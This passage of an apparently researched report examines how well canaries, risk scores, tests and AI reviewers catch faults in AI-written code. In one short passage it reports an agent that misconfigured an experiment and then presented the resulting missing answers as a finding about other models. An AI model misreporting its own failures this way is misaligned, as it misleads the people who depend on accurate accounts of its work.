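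A third choice is to run 50 canaries side by side, each on a separate 1% of traffic. Each change still gets a full day of testing, but half of all requests go to some untested version. If the shop picks a new set of customers for each change, the average customer is in a new canary every other day. Each canary tests one change alone, so the 1,225 possible pairs of changes first run together after release.

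Azure had overlapping rollouts before coding agents existed. Li and colleagues counted more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of clusters, which are groups of servers, received more than one in a day. When errors rise, their system ranks all rollouts in progress by how closely the errors match each one in time and place. It then assesses whether the harm is serious enough to stop the most likely cause. Some errors are unrelated to any rollout. In one case, faults appeared on more than 200 clusters around the time of an update, but defective firmware (software built into the hardware) had caused them.

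Over eight months, the system detected 155 critical failures early. They were in the software on the machines that run customers' programs, and no bad rollout of that software caused a major outage in the period. When the system identified a rollout as the cause of a problem, it was right 92.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that a company can handle hundreds of releases a day, but Azure has an advantage that most companies lack, because its changes reach thousands of clusters at different times. Some cluster nearly always has one change but not the other, so the system can compare their effects. A company that installs two changes on its only cluster in the same minute can't make that comparison.

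### Giving risky changes more attention

There isn't enough live traffic to test every change thoroughly, so it makes sense to use it on the changes most likely to fail. Meta has worked on predicting which those are. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained models on past changes, some of which had caused severe incidents. They then asked how many of those incidents the company would have prevented by holding back the changes the models rated riskiest.

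A simple statistical model scored the risk of each change from facts such as how many files it touched and how well its author knew them. Holding back the riskiest 10% of changes would have caught 27.9% of severe incidents, compared with 10% for choosing at random. A language model trained on Meta's past changes, which read the code itself, raised this to about 42%. Holding back half of all changes would have caught 85% with the simple model and about 89% with the language model. The scores are useful for ranking changes, but even with the language model, a company that released the safest half without further checks would let through about one severe incident in nine.

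Meta first used the scores to relax code freezes, periods such as the Black Friday weekend when teams stop releasing changes because an outage would be especially costly. A freeze blocks harmless changes along with dangerous ones. Meta (2025) says that during one major event in 2024, engineers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with "minimal production impact".

By 2026 Meta was using the same scores to help decide which changes need a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year, that the average change roughly doubled in length, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in changes. The share of changes reviewed within a day was falling. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that merges some changes without human review. To qualify, an AI-written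 change must come from an approved source and have a low enough risk score, and a language model that reads the code must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe.

RADAR also limits the number of changes. Meta's main code-writing agent follows standard instructions for each type of task, such as removing unused code. Each type has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes and qualifies only if its changes have caused no incident in the past 60 days. Approved changes wait before merging so that a person can still object.

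RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes by the time of the paper. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. This comparison is uneven because RADAR picks changes that look safe, and many of them only tidy code. A better comparison would be with similar changes that people had reviewed, but Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the random assignment needed to make it. The results still show that a large company can stop human review of many routine changes without an obvious rise in incidents. The company also puts its changes through automated tests and staged rollouts, so the results are weak evidence about skipping review where those are missing.

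Risk scores may be less reliable for AI-written code. The simple model relied partly on how much experience the author had with a file, and it is unclear what counts as experience when the author is an agent. A model trained on people's mistakes could also miss mistakes that only agents make.

CloudKitchens is preparing for more AI-written code by improving its canary. Dauginis and Chen say careful human review had so far kept quality from falling. After several months of improvements, the company's canaries caught 82% more bad releases than in the previous quarter, while canary releases rose by 28%. They credit better detection, though a higher share of bad releases would produce the same numbers. CloudKitchens also uses a language model to label past releases as good or bad, which lets it estimate how often the canary is wrong.

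*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) proposes letting AI agents decide when to widen a canary and when to roll it back, within limits that people set and with more freedom as the agents earn trust. This would save time, but an agent would still be limited by how much 2,000 requests can reveal.

### Why a clean record proves so little

The faults that a canary misses often cause failures extremely rarely. In 1984, IBM researcher Edward Adams published *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, a study of faults that customers had found in nine large IBM products. Adams estimated how long a single machine would run, on average, before each fault caused a failure. For about a third of the faults, the estimate was around 5,000 years. Fewer than 2% of the faults caused most of the failures that a typical customer encountered.

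A canary of 100 machines that runs for a day has about one chance in 18,000 of triggering a 5,000-year fault, meaning one that occurs on average once in 5,000 years of use on a single machine. A fleet of a million machines would trigger it about 200 times a year. This is why live use keeps turning up faults that no test or canary has found, and why makers of very popular programs learn of faults that makers of unpopular ones never hear about. Adams concluded that most customers shouldn't install fixes for faults they haven't met, because the fix might introduce a worse one. However, a program with 1,000 different 5,000-year faults fails about once every five years on each machine.

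The reverse problem is showing that a system has no such faults. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software whose failure could crash an aircraft, where a common target is less than one failure in a billion hours. Being 95% confident of meeting that target takes three times as many hours without a failure, which is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running day and night, it would still take 34 years. They also considered building several versions of the program independently and letting them vote. The calculated reliability is then much higher, but only if the versions fail independently, and showing that precisely enough takes just as much testing.

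Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached the same limit by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose someone starts with no opinion about how often a system fails, and then watches it run for *t* hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without one is

t / (t + s)

so the chance that it will get through as long again is only one half. The same formula works for requests. If a 1% canary handles 100,000 requests in a day without a single failure, the chance that the first day of full release, with 10 million requests, will also be free of failures is about 1%. This is too gloomy for most real changes because the team has other evidence, such as tests, reviews and its experience with similar code. But the confidence then comes from that evidence, and the quiet canary adds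 little to it.

Frequent releases shorten the operating record further. Strictly, it starts again from zero with each version, since any change can introduce a fault. If a service handles 10 million requests a day and releases 50 versions a day, each version runs for about 200,000 requests. Even if none of them fails, this shows only that the failure rate is probably below one in 67,000. That is plenty for a shop but would be useless for an aircraft, which is why aviation authorities ask for evidence about how engineers built and checked the code.

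### Faults that leave the monitoring normal

Canaries prevent many incidents. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. Davidovič and Beyer say that Google's canary service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that groups at Google that don't use it have noticeably more of them, though those groups may differ in other ways. This evidence concerns only faults that show up in the measurements, and some important kinds of fault don't show up there, however much traffic the canary gets.

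A program can give a wrong answer without raising an error, as when the shop overcharges everyone by two percent. The team could find this fault if they thought to compare the average payment in the canary with that in the control. But order values vary so much that detecting a two percent difference would take about 15,000 orders, assuming their standard deviation is as large as their average. A canary with 2,000 orders a day would need more than a week.

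Some faults even make the canary look healthier than the old version. Dauginis and Chen describe changes to a data format that only the new version could read. The canary had fewer errors because the change had broken the old version. In another example, an engineer accidentally deletes a function that other programs rely on. This leaves nothing in the canary to compare with the control, and the monitoring system can't distinguish an accidental deletion from a deliberate one. CloudKitchens now also tracks operations from start to finish across its most important services, so that a missing step shows up as fewer completed operations.

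Teams can also look for wrong answers by copying live requests to the new version and discarding its answers, a technique called traffic teeing. They can compare the new answers with the old ones while users receive only the old ones. This works well when a change should leave behaviour the same, such as a rewrite for speed, but poorly for a new feature, where the answers are supposed to differ. The team also needs to block the copied requests from having outside effects, such as charging a customer's card a second time.

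Data corruption can stay hidden for months. Suppose the new checkout saves the wrong tax code with each discounted order. Every order goes through, and nobody notices the mistake until an accountant prepares the annual return. By then the shop has released thousands of other changes, the backups contain the same wrong values, and a rollback would not correct the saved orders. Routine checks that compare stored records with each other, such as payments with the bank's figures, can find such a fault much sooner than error counts can.

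This arithmetic doesn't work for security holes, because it assumes that faults turn up at random. Suppose a customer can see other people's orders by changing a number in the web address. Ordinary shoppers never try this, so a canary of any size shows no errors. An attacker does try it, but the server records each stolen page as a successful request. Google notes that its calculation of the harm from a canary leaves out incidents such as data leaks. Outsiders have found exposed data of this kind in apps built with AI tools.

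Other faults appear only under unusually heavy load, which a small canary doesn't create. If the new version makes ten times as many database calls as the old one, a 1% canary raises the load on the shared database by only 9%, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. At 10% of traffic the load nearly doubles, and at 50% it is more than five times the normal level. The database may then collapse for everyone, including customers still on the old version. A team that releases at a quiet hour might reach 100% before the evening rush exposes the problem. Similarly, a canary run in March can't reveal a fault that appears only on 29 February.

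In *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering*, Beckett (2026) points out that the same release can be right on a normal day and disastrous during a partial outage. Beckett calls canaries "manufactured verifiability", an approximate check on an action that nobody can fully verify in advance.

Finally, some harm is permanent. A rollback doesn't recall an email, return a payment or restore a deleted photo that had no backup. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that a canary on part of the traffic may be enough for a self-modifying AI agent that only reads and summarises documents. An agent that can act on the outside world also needs limits on what it may do and a plan for making good any damage. The same reasoning applies to ordinary software. With a million customers, a 1% canary exposes 10,000 people, which is reasonable if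 the fault is a broken button but far too many if the program deletes their files.

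## What controlled experiments show about checks before release

When a fault can do permanent harm, someone has to find it before release. Several experiments have measured how much tests and reviewers miss when AI writes the code. Researchers set the task and change one thing at a time, such as whether a model sees the faulty code before it writes the tests, so they can tell what caused any difference in results. But most of the tasks are small and no customers use the code, so researchers can count the faults that get past a check but can only guess how much harm those faults would do.

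### Code that passes its tests but isn't fit to merge

Most scores for coding agents come from automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its change passes the tests that came with the original human fix. Researchers wanted to find out how many passing changes a project would accept, so they asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 passing changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and didn't know which changes came from a model.

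The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though all of them had originally been merged. Because reviewers' judgements vary a lot, the researchers scored the models relative to that 68%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Users would notice only the changes that didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which makes code harder to maintain. The share with a real defect was therefore lower than half.

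The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had one attempt, whereas a human author can respond to a reviewer's comments. It also favored them in some ways, because people had written the tests and the human fixes averaged only about 17 lines. An earlier comparison used 18 harder tasks whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of those tasks, and none of its passing solutions was ready to merge.

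Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that tests written for one fix can be too strict for other correct solutions. This seems to have been rare in the maintainers' projects. The maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected change for only one of them.

All of these models are now old. Epoch AI, a research group, has since tested 2026 models on its own staff's work, which includes coding, design and research. In the October round, six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks, with about as much background as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In the November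 round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and again no model met the employee standard on any task.

The models did better at well-defined work such as coding than at open-ended work, so the gap between passing tests and being acceptable has probably narrowed for small coding tasks. One of the October failures would have been hard for an automated test to catch. Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models.

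### Trials of maintainability and security

*Echoes of AI* (2025) describes the first randomised trial to test how easily other developers can maintain AI-assisted code. The trial had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, some added a feature to a web application with an AI assistant and others without one. New participants then each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. Those who received AI-assisted code worked about as fast as the others, and their code did not differ significantly in quality.

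This is reassuring about developers who use an assistant and understand what they are building. But it is weak evidence about code that an agent writes on its own and nobody reads closely, because the first-phase developers worked on the code themselves.

The best-known security trials are older and used versions of Codex, an early OpenAI model that mainly completed code as a person typed. In a Stanford experiment published in 2023, 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe that it was secure. Another trial from that period, with 58 students writing in C, found at most about 10% more security bugs among those who had an assistant. Both trials are now outdated, since a current agent can write a whole feature and run a security scanner on it. Researchers have since mostly tested the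 security of models' code without a comparison group of people working unaided.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

If the online shop's agent misreads "10% off" as "10 dollars off", its code charges $40 for a $50 basket instead of $45, and its test checks for $40. The test passes, and it also makes the bug harder to fix, because it will fail when a colleague corrects the formula.

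Tests are most useful when their mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the code. If an agent misreads one request in ten, and a separate tester independently misreads one in ten, both will misread the same request only about once in a hundred. If the tests repeat the agent's misreading, the fault gets through in one request in ten, and adding more tests with the same wrong expected answer doesn't help.

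In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect with five mostly small models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty AI-written solutions to short Python tasks and left out those that crashed or had obvious faults. The models then wrote tests, either from the task description alone or after the faulty code. A test counted as catching the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

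Tests written from the description alone caught 25% of the faults, and tests written after the code caught 14%. At those rates, 75 of every 100 faulty programs would get past the first kind of test and 86 would get past the second.

When a model could see the code, also giving it the description raised fault detection by only about two percentage points. The models seem to have treated the code as the definition of correct behaviour. Asking them to reason step by step, or to check their own tests, didn't solve the problem. With the self-checking instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 78% more tests than it did from the description alone, but caught fewer faults.

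The tests that missed a fault had often reached it. Tests written from the description caught the most faults, even though they often made the program misbehave less frequently than the other tests did. The other tests probably included inputs that the program got wrong, but had the wrong answer recorded as the correct one.

Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is a common measure of test quality, but it wouldn't reveal this. It was at least 95% for every model, whether the model wrote the tests from the description or after the code in the same conversation. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage is a moderately good guide to how many bugs a model's tests will catch, but only when the model writes them from correct code. A team that asks an agent for high coverage can therefore get tests that treat the agent's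 own bugs as correct behavior.

An easy but partial remedy is to have the tests written in a new conversation that contains the request but not the code. The model then can't copy a mistake in the code, but it can still misread an ambiguous request the same way twice, which may explain some of the 75 faults that the better tests missed. The experiment can't show how many, because the researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to find. Larger models would probably catch more faults with both methods, and the gap between the methods might be different.

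### How much AI reviewers catch

A reviewer may notice a fault that tests miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,800 past changes that each contained a known bug. In some cases, a developer's colleague had pointed out the bug before the change was merged, and in others someone had reported it afterwards. The AI reviewers could search the project's code and weren't told there was a bug. A bug counted as caught if it appeared among the five comments the reviewer ranked as most serious.

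On open-source projects, the best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those found afterwards. The bugs found afterwards had all passed whatever checks the project made before merging, so adding the AI reviewer to those checks would have flagged most of them before they could reach users.

That estimate is probably optimistic. Yang and colleagues kept only clearly described bugs that they could trace to a particular change. Some of the open-source fixes may also have been in the models' training data. On private code from a large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project. The changes date from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote many of them, and the results may differ for AI-written code.

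The best overall score by an AI reviewer on the open-source projects rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. The reviewers did worse on bugs that depended on distant parts of the code and on large changes, which is a problem because the typical change has been growing. Some trusted a misleading description of the change. They spent most of their time reading, and the best reviewer ran code in fewer than one step in ten. Telling reviewers to explore the project more thoroughly improved performance by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. Using several agents improved it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

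These figures leave out false alarms, which can make a reviewer useless even if it catches nearly everything. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones.

Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes and 50 are faulty. A reviewer that misses 3.5% of faults catches about 48 of them. If it also rejects 2% of the 950 good changes, it raises 19 false alarms, and most of its warnings are right. If it rejects 59% of them, it raises about 560 false alarms, and only about one warning in 13 is right. Engineers would soon ignore its warnings, as some at Google ignored failed canaries. Giving the model more detailed instructions doesn't reliably help, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*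 (2026) warns that such instructions can make a model criticise correct code even more.

False alarms do more damage when a reviewer can change the code itself. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 the same 116 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote solutions, then reviewed its own and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the solution, couldn't run any code, and returned either the original program or a new version. The researchers used hidden tests to check which programs were correct.

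| Writer | Reviewer | Correct programs | Fixed by review | Broken by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 106 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 | | |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 104 | 26 | 5 |

Review helped GPT-5.5, the weaker writer, a lot. Claude, the stronger writer, produced no more correct programs when it reviewed its own work, and ten fewer when GPT-5.5 reviewed it. Claude writing alone produced slightly more correct programs than GPT-5.5 writing with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost.

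In the trial reported in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the quality of the reviewer seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the writer. Engineers often recommend a different model to avoid shared blind spots, and the paper also cites evidence that models favour their own writing. But GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, and GPT-5.5 and Claude each fixed three of Claude's ten. Some of the repairs may have come just from a second try at the problem. A reviewer that could run tests would probably have broken fewer working programs.

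### People who start from an AI review

Many teams have a person read a change after an AI reviewer has commented on it. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) summarises a trial in which Rosalia Tufano and colleagues tested this practice with 29 professional developers. Developers who started from an AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. Yang and colleagues, who seem to describe the same trial, add that the AI's comments led people to report more minor problems but no more serious ones. The comments didn't save time either.

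This means the two reviews together catch fewer bugs than they would if they were independent. If an AI reviewer catches 64% of bugs and a person independently catches half of the rest, 18% get through, compared with 36% if the person looks only at the places the AI flagged. The trial dates from 2024, and current AI reviewers write better comments, but better comments could also make people more willing to rely on them. A simple precaution is for the person to read the change before the AI's comments.

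### A trial with real users

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned AI-written and human-written changes to live release. Records of ordinary releases are a poor substitute, because teams choose which tasks to give agents and often pick the easy ones.

A large company could run such a trial by randomly assigning each task on a list to a person or an agent. It would also randomly assign each resulting change to either a full human review or automated checks alone, so that it could measure the effect of who wrote the code separately from the effect of the review. All the changes would go through the same staged rollout, and the people tracing failures to their causes wouldn't know who had written the code. The company would have to follow the changes for months, since corrupted data can take that long to surface, and record whether its own monitoring or a customer found each fault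 first.

The trial would need many code changes. If 5% of human-written changes cause incidents, the rate at Amazon Prime Video, the company would need about 8,000 changes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6% among AI-written ones. Severe incidents are rarer, and if one human-written change in 1,000 causes one, the same chance of detecting a doubling would take about 23,500 changes of each kind. Meta's automated reviewer alone has merged several times that many, so the largest companies have enough changes, but most others don't.

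The company could reduce the risk to customers by leaving out changes that move money or delete data, but it would then learn nothing about the most harmful faults.

The company should count incidents per finished feature as well as per change. If agents split a feature into three times as many changes as people do, and each change is as likely to cause an incident as a person's, the feature will cause three times as many incidents even though the rate per change is the same.

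## What code repositories and incident records show

Without such a trial, the best evidence about live software comes from records of ordinary work. GitHub stores the history of millions of projects, and many companies log incidents, which are events where a live system fails or degrades enough to need a response. These records at first appear to conflict. In open-source projects, agents' changes seem to cause no more bugs than people's, but in one large set of company records, incidents per pull request more than tripled as teams adopted AI.

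### How much of the new code reaches users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a matched event study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They paired each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with one who never did and who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, then compared how each pair's output changed. They took the comparison from the year before because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

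The table shows how much output rose between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a GitHub release is a numbered, packaged version with a list of what changed.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
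| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Developers often take up a new tool just as they get busy, which would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at two products that aren't AI tools. Developers who subscribed to GitHub's paid plan had a burst of activity that soon faded. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, still made 23% more commits months later, compared with 109% more for those who adopted agents.

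The figure for lines averages each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from 10 lines a week to 100 counts as much as someone who goes from 1,000 to 10,000. Commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active. The figure for releases comes from a much smaller group, because most developers had made none before adopting a coding agent and so had no baseline. Releases rose 29% among users of Anthropic's Claude Code and hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex.

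Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a "weak-link" model. Each stage needs the output of the stage before it and some human work, such as reviewing a change or deciding what to release. If one stage's output grows by a factor *A* and the human work at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how much a stage depends on the output of the previous one, and ρ measures how easily extra code can replace human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3. The negative ρ means code is a poor substitute for human work. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by only 59% and releases by about 9%. The gains from agents exceed these limits, probably because agents also help prepare commits and pull requests.

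The model assumes that people review everything an agent produces before it counts as output. This assumption fails when a company merges changes nobody has read. Skipping review removes the bottleneck and the protection that review gave the company's users. The model can explain why releases lag behind code, but because of this assumption it can't be used to estimate how much code is merged without review.

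Much of the new software has almost no users. Developers were publishing 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month until early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings for new apps in their first three months didn't grow, and the share of apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Apps without users have nobody to find their bugs, so the amount of code that users are testing has grown much less than the amount of AI-written code.

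Software that people do use may still be changing more with each release. Demirer and colleagues counted only code that someone had already accepted into a project's main branch. In a project that makes releases, such code normally goes into the next one. If pull requests rise 65% and releases rise 20%, each release contains about 38% more pull requests. The figure is rough because the two percentages come from different groups of developers.

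Company records show a similar pattern. Faros's *AI Engineering Report 2026* uses data from 22,000 developers whose companies measure engineering work on the Faros platform. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, each developer merged 16% more pull requests, and the average pull request grew by 51%. Deployments per week fell by about 11%, though only a tenth of the sample recorded them. If these figures held for the same teams, each deployment would carry about 30% more pull requests and about twice as many lines of code.

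Larger releases are riskier even if the code is no worse, just as larger batches are in a canary release. If 5% of changes are bad, as at Amazon Prime Video, increasing a release from 10 changes to 14 raises its chance of containing at least one bad change from 40% to 51%.

More of the code in each release may go unexamined, depending on how reviewers handle the extra work. If they work the same hours, 65% more pull requests leave about 40% less time for each. Chen and Stratton found longer reviews, which suggests that some firms let the queue grow instead of spending less time on each pull request.

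Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the larger releases were worse, because they measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Flat usage could mean that the new apps are poor or that people haven't discovered them. The effects have probably also grown since. Among early users of Claude Code, the increase in commits jumped after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025.

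### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

Researchers compare defects in agents' and people's changes by working backwards from repairs. Suppose a developer at the online shop corrects the line that took off 10 dollars instead of 10 percent, and describes the commit as "fix discount bug". A program searches the project's history for words such as "fix", "bug" and "crash", and finds this commit. It then looks up who last changed the line the developer replaced. If the line came from an agent's pull request, the program labels that pull request bug-inducing. Engineers call this method SZZ, after the initials of its three inventors.

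SZZ has several flaws. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) explains that the original version traces only the lines that a repair deletes. If the shop fixes its negative prices by adding a check that the total is at least zero, the repair deletes nothing, so SZZ can't identify the commit that introduced the bug. If agents' bugs are more often missing cases than wrong lines, SZZ will undercount them.

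SZZ can also trace a bug to the wrong change. An agent that renames a variable throughout a file becomes the last author of every line it touched, including lines with old bugs. Newer versions are designed to ignore changes to comments, layout and structure that don't affect the program's behaviour.

The search for repairs adds errors. A keyword search counts a commit called "fix typo" as a bug fix but misses one called "use customer's time zone", even if it repairs the midnight expiry problem. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) illustrates a stricter approach, which looks for a bug report's number in the commit's description. This approach misses every bug that someone fixed without filing a report.

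These methods all miss bugs that nobody has fixed yet. They also can't distinguish a bug that a colleague noticed the same afternoon from one that affected customers for a month.

### Agents' changes after merging

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used the SZZ algorithm to identify bug-inducing commits in 2,275 merged pull requests from five agents and 2,275 from people. All came from popular Python projects, with equal numbers from agents and people in each project and period. The researchers divided the time each project had used agents into four parts. In every part, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of people's contained a bug-inducing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, and it was tiny even there.

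This is good evidence that agents' merged changes were about as safe as people's. But the comparison leaves out the changes reviewers rejected, and they rejected a larger share of the agents' work. Projects merged about 85% of people's pull requests. After adjusting for differences between projects, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimate merge rates of 84% for Claude Code, 74% for Codex and 43% for Devin, Cognition's agent. The result therefore reflects both the agents and the reviewers, and it can't show how safe the agents' changes would be without review.

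Two other features of the comparison probably favour the agents. Developers mostly gave them repetitive, well-defined tasks, such as updating documentation, which rarely break anything. The researchers also counted a pull request as human if it carried no trace of an agent, so some of the "human" code must have come from developers who used AI and submitted the result under their own names. If AI-written code does have more bugs, counting some of it as human would hide part of the difference.

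*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a much larger study, reached a similar result with a cruder method. It covered 180 million repositories and more than 60 million bug fixes. For each fix, the researchers looked at the previous commit to the same file. An agent had written that commit less often than its share of the project's commits would predict, and this held for all three agents in the analysis. In a check of 357 cases, this method agreed with line-by-line tracing 99% of the time on whether an agent or a person had introduced the bug.

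That sample is large enough to rule out chance, but its size doesn't remove bias. The researchers counted only fixes that people wrote, which excludes repairs made by agents. Teams that use agents to write code probably also use them to repair it.

Researchers can also count how often developers undo a change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days.

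| Author | Share reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 96 |
| People | 11.5% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 61 |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. Those two agents differed more from each other than either did from people, so an average for "AI-written code" would hide much of the difference between agents. Developers may also choose different agents for different jobs. The comparison with people is imprecise because Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects that also used agents, while most of the agents' pull requests came from other projects.

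Kraishan detected reverts by searching later commits to each pull request's most-changed file for messages about undoing something. In a busy file, such a message could easily refer to someone else's change. The search would also miss bad code that a developer rewrote without mentioning it in the commit message.

Kraishan also measured how much later work each change seemed to need. Claude Code did best per line, with a median of 0.5 follow-up commits for every 100 lines changed, compared with 5.3 for people. But its pull requests were nearly ten times as long, and dividing by lines favors anyone who writes long changes. The number of follow-up commits per pull request was about the same for both.

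Changes that nobody reverts can still contain serious faults. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 merged pull requests that agents wrote to fix bugs in Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a static analysis tool, on the code before and after each merge. About 16% of the pull requests introduced at least one new warning, mostly about code that would be hard to maintain. Only 48 warnings concerned likely bugs, but SonarQube gave 41 of those its highest severity rating.

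Nearly half of the likely bugs were calls to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which normally crashes a Python program when it reaches that line. Any project could have run the same tool before merging, so a user who was the first to hit one of these faults did testing that the tool could have done. However, Cynthia and colleagues didn't look for failures in use, and some of the warnings may be false alarms. They also had no human-written fixes for comparison.

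These three studies of pull requests all start from the same dataset, so they are not independent. Li, Zhang and Hassan built it for *AIDev* (2026) from 932,791 pull requests that agents had opened by August 2025. All three studies used the pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues added pull requests up to November 2025. Current agents are much better than the ones in these data, but developers now trust them with harder tasks and may check their work less carefully, so the studies' figures could be too high or too low for 2026.

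### What company records show

Open-source history rarely includes what happened on a live system. Faros connects code changes with companies' incident logs, so its data is closer to what users experience. It used about two years of data, ending in early 2026, to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

| Measure | Change from low to high use of AI |
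|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% |

Faros defines an incident as an outage, a security event or a system failure that reaches real users. It reported that the probability of an incident for each merged pull request had more than tripled, but later corrected this in an article on its website, calling the figure "a ratio, not a probability". One pull request can lead to several incidents, and some incidents have nothing to do with the latest change. If a cloud provider goes down and ten services fail, a company may log ten incidents even though no one merged faulty code.

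The headline figure is also inconsistent with the others. If monthly incidents rose 58% and incidents per pull request rose 243%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but Faros found that each developer merged 16% more of them. The figures most likely come from different sets of teams, and a few teams with very large increases probably pull up the average.

If the number of developers stayed the same, a 58% rise in incidents and a 16% rise in pull requests mean that incidents per pull request rose by about 36%. The same calculation for bugs gives 33%, close to the 28.7% that Faros reports. A rise of about a third is therefore more believable than a tripling. Users still face 58% more incidents a month, however many pull requests caused them.

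Even the smaller figure may not be due to AI. Teams used more AI as time went on, so comparing low and high use mostly means comparing earlier and later periods. The figure therefore includes any effects of other changes over those two years, such as customer numbers, staff cuts or better detection of incidents. Faros had no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed low. It also published only statistically significant results, which tends to exaggerate effects.

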